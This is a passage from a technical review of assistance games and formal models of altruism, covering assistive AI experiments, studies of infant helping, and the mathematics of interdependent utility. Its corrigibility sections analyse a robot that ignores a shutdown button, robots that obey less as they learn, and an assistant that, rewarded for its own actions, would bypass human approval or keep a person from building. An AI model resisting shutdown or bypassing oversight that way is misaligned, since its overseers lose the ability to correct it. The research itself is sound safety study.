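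A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses about the house were wrong and lowered its score. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, then uses a tree search to compare possible sequences of actions based on these predictions. A simulated builder working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 block actions. With AssistanceZero's help, completion rose to 80% and the builder's actions fell to 158, with the assistant building 27% of the house.

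The system also needs a model of the person to train with. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Pure imitation predicted people's actions well, but the resulting models built too slowly. The researchers combined the two in a planner guided by imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. AssistanceZero saved this simulated builder about 65 actions per house, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved 4 or 5. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The players were impressed by how it responded to correction: when a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it broke the other misplaced ones. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test it against a full RLHF system, so its advantage over the usual way of training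 assistants remains a conjecture.

People usually also say what they want, though often ambiguously. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) combines inverse planning with instructions such as "Can you pass me the red key?". Its system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a joint plan for herself and the robot and mentions part of it. A language model estimates how probable her words would be under each plan, and the robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. The robot updates its beliefs on her actions but not on its own, because otherwise it might infer from having stood still so far that her goal needs no help.

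In 30 puzzles with doors, keys and gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.31 when it used only actions and 0.55 when it used only words. The average for human raters was 0.67. CLIPS could also help when the goal stayed unclear. When a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both of the gems she might want. But CLIPS cannot ask which door she means, and its method of listing every goal and plan becomes impractical when there are many of them.

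Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, added the missing questions. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose what the user might mean, simulate the answers to possible questions, and estimate how much better the resulting action would be. It asks only if

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{act}} \text{ after the answer}] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}} > V_{\text{act}} \text{ now}$$

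where $V_{\text{act}}$ is the value of acting and each $C$ is a cost to the user. This is the kitchen calculation in general form. It differs from asking whatever would reduce uncertainty most, because an answer that wouldn't change the action has no value.

In a household cooking simulation where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, when users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on corrections and needed fewer clarifications overall, while the other methods needed more. Reasoning models without this calculation tended to ask less the more they reasoned, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve an answer to their first interpretation.

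REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and a language model played the users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) provides evidence from real people. Training an assistant to clarify brought its results closer to the intended target and reduced its token use by about 1,420 tokens (units of text) per round.

### Confidence in a wrong model

A robot in an assistance game defers less as it learns. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders, and found that it eventually obeyed only when the order was the best one. They defend this behavior because such a robot, if its model is correct, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. For example, a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes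 over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

This is a good defense of a robot whose probabilities are correct, but a robot's probabilities can be wrong. In the earlier example, a pillar may have hidden the right-hand cupboard from the woman. After four steps, a robot that overlooks this possibility values opening the left door at 9.4, when the correct value is about −0.1. Asking which cupboard she wants might not help, because someone who doesn't know about the right-hand one will say "left". The robot would have to ask whether she had seen the right-hand one.

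Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can make an off switch ineffective. In his example, the robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, which does harm half the time. In that 5% of cases, the robot takes an action worth −50 to the person while calculating that it is worth 54. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, and she can gain at most 2, so she expects to lose whatever orders she gives. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

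If the designer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, she can achieve an expected value of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can take a route where nobody can press the button. Carey's remedy is therefore partial, though it moves the safety requirement from the whole reward model to one small component that engineers can check.

Milli and colleagues offer another partial remedy. When their robot's model left out something the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient, so a designer who is unsure which features matter should include more of them. A robot that uses the preferences that best explain the person's orders can be expected to follow her first order nearly always, so if it is about to refuse that order, its model is probably missing something and it should obey. Both remedies still depend on a model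 of human behavior, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that inferred rewards are highly sensitive to many plausible errors in such models.

A robot can resist correction even when the true goal is on its list of possible goals. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A and can keep it possible only by putting her block at the side, but that move also fits B. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone can raise its probability of A from $b$ to at most $2b/(1+b)$. A starting probability of 0.2 rises to at most 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B.

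Lazarski and Fisac have the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B would have got a slightly more reliable response by placing her block on top, so a block at the side indicates A. As her choices become more reliable, the robot's probability of A approaches 1 from any starting point. One objection is that a robot like this will misread people who aren't trying to signal. They reply that it still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. Their proof covers only games in which the person loses nothing by signaling, and they tested the method only on this building task.

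### Whether there is one reward to learn

A robot that is unsure which reward function a person has may still assume that she has one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this assumption is false if human values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be ranked on a common scale. Asking more questions wouldn't help in that case, because the robot would be estimating something that doesn't exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also criticize preference-based alignment, propose that general-purpose assistants instead follow a normative ideal of what a good assistant does.

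The objection matters little in the kitchen, where the woman wants one cupboard or the other and the robot doesn't need to know how she ranks friendship against honesty. It becomes serious when the assistant advises someone on a career or a medical treatment, because a reward function that ranks every outcome may impose a ranking that person doesn't have.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, relax the related assumption that what she wants stays fixed. They let $\theta$ change from round to round of a repeated game and give the first efficient learning algorithms proved to work in this setting. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes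 RP and NP are equal, and most theorists believe they are not. However, the results assume that changes in $\theta$ do not depend on what the assistant does, so they do not cover an assistant that influences what people want, including one that makes their preferences easier to satisfy.

### A helper with no stake of its own

In an assistance game, the robot's payoff is exactly the person's reward. This corresponds to an altruistic weight of $\lambda = 1$, but the robot has no reward of its own to give up, so the question of how much to sacrifice for her doesn't arise. Every loss in the kitchen calculation is hers, including the 1 for being asked. The robot's effort in opening a door counts only if it matters to her.

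The off-switch argument relies on this. Suppose the robot earned a bonus $b$ for each door it opened. Acting at once would then beat waiting for her approval by $(b - 20)(1 - p)$, where 20 is the harm done by a wrong door. The robot would still defer if the bonus were below 20, but above 20 it would bypass her however unsure it was. Laidlaw and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem when they tried training an assistant only on the points from its own actions. They warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the building itself.

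In an assistance game, the helper has no stake of its own, which suits a machine that has no interests to protect. But people who help usually give something up, and the game has no term for how much they are willing to lose.

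## Setting the weight on another's outcome: models of human helping

A person who gets up to open a cupboard for someone else spends a little effort and gains nothing directly. Cognitive scientists explain this by supposing that the helper's reward includes the other person's reward, multiplied by an altruistic weight. If helping costs the helper $c$ and benefits the recipient by $b$, a helper with weight $w$ helps when

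$$w\,b > c$$

Someone with a positive weight will accept a loss to help the other person, someone with a negative weight will accept a loss to hinder them, and someone with a weight of zero is indifferent to their outcome. A weight of 1 counts both people equally. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, a positive weight $w$ corresponds to $\lambda = w/(1+w)$, so a weight of 1 is $\lambda = 0.5$.

### Infants who help without being asked

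The helping that these models try to explain starts early in life. In *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello tested 24 infants aged 18 months using ten situations. Each situation had one version in which an adult the infant had just met ran into a problem, and a control version with the same events but no problem. In one situation, for example, the adult dropped a marker and reached for it in vain, while in the control he threw it down on purpose. Each infant saw five situations with the problem and the other five without it.

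In six of the ten situations, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when there was a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help. In 84% of cases they helped within the first ten seconds, while the adult was still looking only at the object and hadn't mentioned the problem. The adult never rewarded or praised them.

The controls matter because an infant might just enjoy handing things over. When the adult throws the marker down on purpose, $b$ falls to zero but the effort and any fun stay the same, so the extra helping after an accidental drop suggests a positive weight on the adult's goal. It doesn't show how large the weight is, because picking up a marker takes so little effort that a weight of 0.05 might be enough.

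A failure to help is harder to interpret, because a helper that gets the goal wrong can behave just like one that puts zero weight on the other's outcome. Three young chimpanzees raised by humans reliably fetched objects that a person was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem, such as closed doors. Warneken and Tomasello think the chimpanzees were willing to help but less able to see what the person needed.

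### Helping and hindering in a maze

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, built the weight into an agent that plans. The helper's reward in state $s$ for action $a$ is

$$R_{\text{helper}}(s,a) = w\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{recipient}}(s,a')\right] - c(s,a)$$

where $a'$ is the recipient's action and $c$ is the cost of the helper's own. The helper predicts $a'$ from a model of how the recipient plans. Nothing in the formula mentions pushing, clearing a path or stepping aside, yet a planner with a positive $w$ will do any of these when it serves the recipient's goal. With a negative $w$, the same planner blocks the way.

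An observer can infer the weight someone puts on another's outcome by inverse planning, just as it infers a goal. Suppose a housemate is standing by the closed left cupboard as the woman with the plates approaches. An open door is worth 1 to her. Opening it costs him 1 and standing still costs 0.1, the costs Ullman and colleagues used for moving and staying put. The observer starts out considering weights of 2, 0 and −2 equally likely, and the housemate chooses noisily with $\beta = 2$.

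| Housemate's weight | Chance that he opens the door | Posterior if he opens it | Posterior if he stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.439 |
| −2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.510 |

If he opens the door, he is probably a helper. If he stands still, he probably isn't, but the observer can hardly tell whether he is indifferent or hostile.

To test whether people reason this way, Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults animations of two agents in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted one of these, and about 40% of its moves failed. The large agent could push the small one and, in half of the 24 scenarios, a boulder. At four points in each scenario, the viewers, who weren't told the small agent's goal, chose whether the large agent wanted to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent, or hinder it.

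The rival model predicted viewers' judgments from ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether it was changing, and used no planning. Overall, the two models did about equally well, correlating with the judgments at 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cues. The cue model did slightly better for the flower and the tree. But inverse planning reached 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering, compared with 0.67 and 0.66, because the cue model often failed to distinguish helping from hindering. The cue model also transferred badly from scenarios without a boulder to those with one, where its correlation was only 0.42.

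The comparison somewhat favors Ullman and colleagues' model, because they chose ranges for some of its parameters that fitted these scenarios well. The model still has a real advantage, because whether one agent pushing another is helping or hindering depends on where the second agent wants to go, which can't be determined from distances alone.

The model's inferences differed from viewers' judgments for some kinds of help. In one scenario, the small agent was already close to its goal when the large one came up, pushed it a single step and left for the tree. Viewers took this as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it wasn't, because the small agent barely needed the push and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to succeed. In their formula, $b$ is then close to zero, so the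 helper has almost no reason to act. They suggest that a helper might value the recipient's prospects as well as the reward the recipient receives.

### The sign of the weight and its size

A helper may also have nothing to do. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the same maze model to animate a robot and a walking cube of cheese. In one animation, the robot had a positive weight on the cheese's outcome, but the cheese reached its goal without help, so the robot went to its own goal and looked indifferent. A designer therefore can't conclude much about a machine's care for others from situations in which nobody needs help. Chandra and colleagues then searched for movements that would make a simulated viewer most confident about the relationship between the characters. In one study, people were nine times more likely to identify the relationship correctly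 from these animations than from ones made with ordinary planning.

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, extended the approach to more realistic scenes. Their dataset contains 500 animations of pairs of agents that have limited vision and different strengths, and that push objects around under simulated physics. Each agent $i$ has a social weight $\alpha$ towards the other agent $j$, and its reward is

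$$R_i = (1-|\alpha|)\,R(s,g_i) + \alpha\,R(s,g_j) + C(a)$$

where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the two agents' goals and $C(a)$ accounts for the cost of the action. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this is the familiar blend of self and other. But Netanyahu and colleagues used only −1, 0 and 1, and at either extreme the agent's own goal drops out. In *Help or Hinder*, too, an agent that helps has no goal of its own to give up. Helpers in both sets of animations sacrifice effort and nothing else.

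Netanyahu and colleagues' inverse planner proposes goals, weights and strengths, simulates the resulting movements, and keeps the proposals whose movements match the video. On 100 test videos, it classified the relationship as friendly, adversarial or neutral with 88% accuracy. People reached 99%, and two neural networks reached 77% and 61%. Those networks used designs from 2016 and 2019 and learned from only 320 videos, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The categories don't match the weights exactly, because two agents with weights of zero count as friendly if they share a goal.

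There is good evidence that people can tell whether the weight an agent places on another's outcome is positive or negative, and that a planner can too. Neither experiment asked viewers how much one agent cared about the other, so a designer choosing between weights of 0.3 and 0.9 needs a different kind of evidence.

### One weight per person or one per relationship

The formula does not specify whether $w$ depends only on the helper or also on the person being helped. A generous person might give a high weight to everyone's outcomes, or someone might give a high weight to a sister's outcomes and almost none to a stranger's.

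Powell (2022), in *Adopted Utility Calculus*, proposes that infants' first idea of a social bond is one person consistently taking on another's goals and needs. On this account, infants can make sense of helpers, imitators and social groups just by noticing whose utility someone has adopted, without an inborn moral sense or concept of coalitions. The weight a person places on another's outcome is therefore specific to their relationship.

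*Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 104 infants aged 14 and 15 months. The infants watched one character help another push a boulder up a hill, and a third character push it back down. Later, the helper and the hinderer each moved a wall out of another character's way. When that character was the original recipient, infants looked longer if the hinderer moved the wall, which suggests they were surprised. When it was a new character, their looking times didn't differ. The infants seemed to have learned which character cared about the original recipient, rather than which was nice in general.

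The effect was small, and several large preregistered studies have failed to replicate an older finding that infants prefer helpers to hinderers. But this result is about expecting someone to help, which is different from liking them, so those failures don't count directly against it. Two further experiments in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) concern the size of the weight a character puts on another's outcome, as well as its sign. After seeing a character help some recipients in preference to others, infants inferred whose needs it would put first in a pairing they hadn't seen.

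All this evidence is about how observers think of helpers. It fits a model with a separate weight $w_{ij}$ for each helper $i$ and recipient $j$, but a designer would have to choose or estimate many more numbers.

Relationships also affect behavior in ways that no weight on the other's welfare can capture. According to *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, published in September 2026, one such factor is discomfort. Two people who share a burrito can bite from the same end, fetch a knife or go without. Leaving out scaling constants, the pair's utility for an action is

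$$U(a) = \text{reward}(a) - \text{effort}(a) - \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

Risk here is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, $I$ is their intimacy on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the discomfort falls as intimacy increases.

In six preregistered experiments, 1,554 American adults read short stories like this one and gave their judgments before and after learning what the pair did. Readers inferred that colleagues who bit from the same burrito wanted it more than lovers who did. When readers didn't know the relationship, they took sharing bites as a sign of intimacy, but less so if the pair were very hungry or the knife was far away. The full model's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.987 or higher. A version without discomfort hardly responded to the relationship, and a version with only discomfort missed the effects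 of hunger and effort. With the scaling constants fitted to the food stories, the full model also predicted judgments about lending a hairbrush or an unlocked phone, with a correlation of 0.977. These correlations are for average judgments, so individual readers were less predictable.

In this model, intimacy is separate from the altruistic weight. Coworkers can care strongly about each other's success and still not want to share a spoon. Confusing the two can distort estimates of weights from behavior. Suppose a man has a weight of 0.6 towards both his brother and a colleague, and that wiping soup off either one's chin benefits them by 10 and takes him 3 in effort. He feels no discomfort with his brother, so he helps (6 against 3). With the colleague, he feels discomfort of 5 on top of the effort, so he doesn't help (6 against 8). An observer who ignores discomfort will conclude that his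 weight towards the colleague is below 0.3, when it is actually 0.6.

### Measuring the weight from choices

Psychologists measure the weight as a welfare trade-off ratio, which is how much of their own welfare a person will give up to provide one unit to someone else. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (2025) defines the chooser's utility as their own welfare plus the ratio times the other person's welfare, so the ratio is equal to $w$.

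Suppose Alice will give up 6 so that Bob gains 10, but she won't give up 7. The first choice implies that $10w$ is at least 6, and the second that it is at most 7, so her weight towards Bob is between 0.6 and 0.7. (On the blended scale, $\lambda$ is between about 0.38 and 0.41.) Asking whether she would give up 6.5 would halve the interval. The estimate also gives testable predictions. If her weight is constant, she should give up 30 for Bob to gain 50, but not 35.

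Real tasks use a list of such offers to find the point at which the person switches. *Imagining the Future Aged Self Reduces Ageism* (2026) includes choices between ¥10 for another person and an amount for oneself, ranging from a gain of ¥15 to a loss of ¥3, which covers weights from 1.5 to −0.3. Someone at the bottom of the range would rather lose ¥3 than see the other person gain ¥10.

A list like this assigns a weight to anyone who switches once, even if a fixed weight describes them poorly. Andreoni and Miller (2002) ran a stronger test in *Giving According to GARP*. They had 176 economics students divide tokens with an anonymous partner, and varied how many points a token was worth to each side. At one extreme, a token was worth 4 points if kept and 1 if passed on, so students gave up 4 points for each point their partner received. At the other, a token was worth 1 point if kept and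 4 if passed on, so they gave up 0.25 points for each point their partner received.

GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, tests whether someone's choices could all come from one stable set of preferences. Only 18 students violated this or a related axiom, and only 3 of them by more than a trivial amount. In comparison, 78% of simulated students choosing at random from the eight standard budgets failed. People's giving is therefore consistent, but someone can give consistently without putting a fixed weight on the other person's outcome.

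Someone with a fixed weight $w$ should give away every token when each point the other person receives costs the giver less than $w$ points, and keep every token when it costs more. Two groups of students fit this pattern. About 23% always kept everything, which shows only that their weights were below the lowest price of giving they faced (0.33 per point for most students and 0.25 for the rest). Another 6% gave every token to whichever person would get more points from it, as someone with a weight of about 1 would.

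A third group, 14% of the students, always equalized the payoffs, and no fixed weight fits their choices. If an equalizer has 40 tokens, each worth 4 points to her if she keeps it and 1 point to her partner if she passes it, she passes 32, leaving both people with 32 points. She gave up 4 points to give her partner 1 when she passed the last token, so her weight must be at least 4. With the values reversed, she passes 8, and again both have 32. She refuses to pass a ninth, which would make her lose 1 point and give her partner 4, so her weight can be at most 0.25. Her choices are consistent, but she cares about the gap between the two payoffs.

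The remaining students resembled one of these three types without matching it exactly. Of all the students, including those who matched a type exactly, 47% were closest to selfish, 30% to equalizing and 22% to maximizing the total.

Some students also disliked being behind. In a further set of choices, they could lower the value of every point. In one, full value would pay them \$1 and their partner \$13. Lowering the value costs both people money, so with a fixed weight it makes sense in this case only if $w$ is below about −0.08. Andreoni and Miller estimated that 23% of people have such preferences. A designer could accommodate both equalizers and jealous people by letting the weight depend on who is ahead, which would add at least one parameter.

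### Need, reputation and error

Even a precise estimate from a choice task may not measure concern for the other person, partly because the task uses money. If 10 dollars does a poor recipient twice as much good as it would do Alice, a constant weight of 0.65 on his welfare will appear as a weight of 1.3 on his dollars. She will give more to people in need without caring about them any more than about others. Her weight on their welfare may also rise with need, but only measuring $b$ in terms of welfare could separate the two explanations.

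Being observed affects giving too. Andreoni and Miller list anonymity among the conditions known to change how people divide money, and they took care to keep their students' choices private. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* treats the ratio as the sum of several motives, including direct concern, norms and reputation. If Alice gives up 6 for Bob to gain 10 when others are watching, but only 3 when they aren't, half of her public weight comes from being watched, and a machine trained to reproduce her public choices would learn to be kind when people can see it.

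Infants are useful here because they probably don't yet worry about reputation, according to Warneken and Tomasello's review, *The roots of human altruism* (2009). The review also reports that rewarding infants for helping makes them less inclined to help. In the formula, a reward $r$ is added to $w\,b$ and should make helping more likely, so either the weight $w$ falls when someone offers a reward, or the infant's motive was never a sum of this kind.

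Relationships can also shift the weight in unexpected directions. *Perceiving greater commitment increases selfishness among disagreeable people* uses a task with 60 trade-offs between people and their partners, and reports that disagreeable people were more selfish when they believed their partner was more committed to them. A model that sets the weight only by the type of relationship would not capture this effect.

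Finally, some generosity may be accidental. Hutcherson and colleagues found that some generous choices look like noise in the decision process rather than a preference for giving. The noisy-rational model shows how this could happen. The probability of giving is

$$P(\text{give}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(w\,b - c)\right)}$$

Suppose Carl has a weight of only 0.2 and is asked to give up 6 so that someone else gains 10. Giving leaves him worse off by 4, even after counting the other person's gain at that weight. With $\beta = 0.5$ he still gives 12% of the time. An observer who treated any one of these gifts as error-free would infer a weight of at least 0.6. Carl can also err by refusing when his weight favors giving, but a low weight favors refusing most offers, so most of his mistakes look generous.

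The remedy is to estimate $w$ and $\beta$ together from many choices. The weight $w$ is then the price at which the person gives half the time, and $\beta$ determines how sharply their choices change around that price. Andreoni and Miller's results limit how much noise can explain about human giving, since largely random choices would have failed their consistency test far more often than the students' choices did. But the students had calculators and no reason to hurry. People helping in a kitchen usually have no calculator and less time, so their choices may be noisier.

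## Keeping mutual care well defined

In the models of human helping, a helper's weight multiplied the other person's own reward. Suppose Alice cares instead about how well Bob's life is going for him overall, which depends partly on how well hers is going. Calculating either person's total utility then requires knowing the other's. Economists call such definitions interdependent utility functions. Caring about another agent's total utility, including the part that comes from caring about others, is called nested altruism. These circular definitions usually still produce a number, but sometimes they produce none, or one that makes no sense.

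### Two agents

Let $u_1$ be Alice's private utility, which comes from her own situation alone, and $U_1$ her total utility. If she gives weight $a$ to Bob's total and he gives weight $b$ to hers, then

$$U_1 = u_1 + a\,U_2, \qquad U_2 = u_2 + b\,U_1$$

Substituting the second equation into the first and collecting terms gives

$$U_1 = \frac{u_1 + a\,u_2}{1 - ab}$$

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and Bob gets a private benefit of 10 while Alice gets nothing. Bob's utility rises by 10, which raises Alice's by 5. That raises Bob's by 2.5, which raises Alice's by 1.25, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the effect by $ab = 0.25$, so the additions shrink and the totals converge to about 6.67 for Alice and 13.33 for Bob.

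The series converges whenever $ab$ is between −1 and 1. Alice can therefore care about Bob more than about herself, with a weight of 2, as long as his weight on her is below 0.5. At $ab = 1$, each round trip adds as much as the one before, so the series doesn't converge. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, give the example of two people who each have a utility equal to 1 plus the other's, which no pair of numbers can satisfy.

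When the weights are above 1, the equations have a solution again, but it can be misleading. In *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, Jamison (2011) considers two players who each have a private payoff of 1 and give the other's utility a weight of 2. If they keep updating their utilities in response to each other, these go from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. Yet the equation $U = 1 + 2U$ has the solution $U = -1$, which would give both players negative utility even though they have positive payoffs and care about each other. Jamison therefore defines total utility as the limit of the updating process, which rules out solutions that the process never approaches.

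Strong hostility causes the same problem. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy their own whiskey and give the other's utility a weight of −2. Solving the equations shows that Hatfield's total utility is $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ times his enjoyment of his own whiskey plus $\tfrac{2}{3}$ times McCoy's enjoyment of his, so both men abstain out of hatred.

When the system is well behaved, Bob's private utility has $a$ times the weight of Alice's own in the formula for $U_1$. She therefore ranks outcomes exactly as she would if she gave weight $a$ to his private utility and ignored his concern for her. The loop only multiplies both terms by $1/(1-ab)$.

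This holds only if each person's own utility enters at full strength, which it does not in the blend used earlier, with $(1-\lambda)$ on self and $\lambda$ on other. If Alice and Bob both use $\lambda = 0.5$ and apply it to each other's totals, each person's total works out to 2/3 of their own private utility plus 1/3 of the other's. Alice gives Bob's total the same weight as her own private utility, but only half of that total comes from his private utility, so his ends up with half the weight of hers.

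Jamison shows that, oddly, this can give an altruist more reason to cooperate with an egoist than with a fellow altruist. In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0 if they cooperate and −6 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator −9. An altruist with $\lambda = 0.5$ gains 3 by cooperating rather than defecting against an egoist, whatever the egoist does, but only 1 against a fellow altruist. Jamison explains that betrayal hurts the fellow altruist less, because the betrayer's gain is some consolation. A designer who doesn't want a helper to be more considerate towards selfish people can avoid this by counting everyone's private utility in full.

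### Three or more agents

For a larger group, put the weights in a matrix $A$, where the entry $a_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s total, with zeros on the diagonal. Then

$$U = u + AU, \qquad U = (I - A)^{-1}u = u + Au + A^2u + A^3u + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $Au$ is care for the others' private utility, $A^2u$ is care for their care, and so on. The series converges for every $u$ exactly when all the eigenvalues of $A$, the factors by which it stretches certain patterns of utility, are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

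Let Alice, Bob and Dana each give the other two a weight of 0.4. Adding their three equations shows that the sum of their totals, $S$, equals the sum of their private utilities, $s$, plus $0.8S$, so $S = 5s$. Putting this back into Alice's equation gives

$$U_1 = 2.14\,u_1 + 1.43\,u_2 + 1.43\,u_3$$

Bob's private utility now counts 0.67 times as much as Alice's own, although she gave his total utility a weight of only 0.4. The extra weight comes through Dana, because Alice cares about Dana, who cares about Bob. This indirect effect requires a third person. It can change Alice's decisions. If she could give up 6 units of private utility so that Bob gains 10, she would refuse with a weight of 0.4 on his private utility but accept with a weight of 0.67.

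| Weight on each other total | Coefficient on own private utility | Coefficient on each other's | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 2.14 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | no solution | no solution | none |
| 0.6 | −1.25 | −1.88 | signs reversed |

At 0.5 the summed equation becomes $S = s + S$, which has no solution unless the private utilities sum to zero. At 0.6 a program would solve the equations without reporting an error, but every coefficient in the solution is negative, so each of the three would prefer less for everybody, including themselves.

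With $n$ agents who all give each other weight $w$, the effective weight is $w/(1-(n-2)w)$, and the system is well behaved only if $(n-1)w$ is below 1. Ten agents with weights of 0.1 have an effective weight of 0.5. Adding an eleventh with the same weights raises $(n-1)w$ to 1, and the system has no solution. Someone who tests a care objective on a small group and then deploys it in a larger one has to reduce the weights or recheck the matrix.

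Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, gives the general treatment, using the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. For non-negative weights, the condition is that there are positive numbers $d_1, \dots, d_n$ such that

$$d_i > \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\,d_j \quad \text{for every } i$$

The $d$'s rescale the agents' utilities. The condition is that some choice of scales makes each agent's own term outweigh all the care it directs at others. This is true whenever each agent's weights on the others add up to less than 1, but it can also be true when they don't. For example, if Alice's weight on Bob is 2 and his on her is 0.4, then $d_1 = 2.2$ and $d_2 = 1$ satisfy the condition. When the condition holds, the total utilities are unique and no coefficient in the solution is negative, so one person's private gain never lowers anyone's total.

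Bergstrom also extends the theory to infinitely many agents, which economists need to model families that continue indefinitely. Suppose every generation gives a weight of 0.4 to its parents' total and 0.4 to its children's. Solving the system gives an effective weight of 0.5 on parents and children and 0.25 on grandparents and grandchildren, halving with each further generation. People therefore end up caring about their grandchildren and later descendants, even though each generation's objective directly includes only its parents and children.

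### Whether the formula fits anyone's preferences

Equations with a sensible solution may still misdescribe the people involved. In *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) prove under what conditions such equations can represent people's preferences. They start with altruism towards the other's private value, and assume that each person's preferences can be written as a weighted sum of both people's private values. For two people, the remaining condition is midvalue consistency. Suppose Alice thinks that going from one free evening a week to three would improve Bob's life as much as going from three to six. Bob has to agree, and the two must also agree on every other such midpoint in his outcomes and hers. If and only if they do, the same private value function for each person can be used in both people's formulas. Otherwise, at least one person's formula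 misrepresents the other's private value.

For three or more people, the weighted sum also requires that trade-offs between some people's outcomes don't depend on how the others are doing. This rules out any concern for equality, so the sum can't describe people like the students who always equalized the payoffs in Andreoni and Miller's experiment.

Simon and colleagues then let each person care about the other's total value, and ask when the loop can be removed. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two people's formulas, linear or not, a solution can be written locally in terms of private values alone provided that

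$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial V_2}\,\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial V_1} \neq 1$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the total values. In the linear case this is just $ab \neq 1$, so it lets through the absurd solution with weights of 2. Simon and colleagues reply that a decision analyst who asks people for weights that add up to 1 will rarely run into it. That is a fair answer for an analyst interviewing a couple, but a program that learns its weights from data needs an explicit check that the updating converges.

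The condition is also only local. Ray and Vohra take an example from other economists in which each of two lovers has a utility equal to the square root of the other's. Both utilities can be 1 or both can be 0, so the same facts fit a happy couple and an unhappy one. To exclude this, Ray and Vohra require "coherence", which means that every combination of actions has a unique solution and there is no runaway growth.

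For large groups, Simon and colleagues reduce the number of weights by adding an imaginary member that stands for the group. Each person cares only about the group's total value, which depends partly on each person's value. Ten people then need 20 weights linking them to the group instead of 90 linking them to each other. However, nobody can favor a friend, because everyone has to rank the other members' outcomes the same way the group does.

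All of this relies on utility numbers that can be compared between people. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) uses rankings instead. It models a parent as a function that takes the child's ranking of the options and returns the ranking the parent will act on. The parent also has core preferences, which determine how the parent ranks options that the child likes equally.

Suppose a parent's core ranking is soup, pizza, salad, and the child's is pizza, salad, soup. One function Dziewulski and Woźny consider adds up the ranks, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Pizza gets 5 points, soup 4 and salad 3, so the parent serves pizza. If a formula instead adds 0.2 times the child's utility to the parent's own, the choice can change with the scale of the child's utilities, even when the child's ranking stays the same. If both assign utilities of 3, 2 and 1 to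 their first, second and third choices, the parent serves soup (3.2 against 2.6 for pizza). If the child's utilities are 30, 20 and 10, the parent serves pizza.

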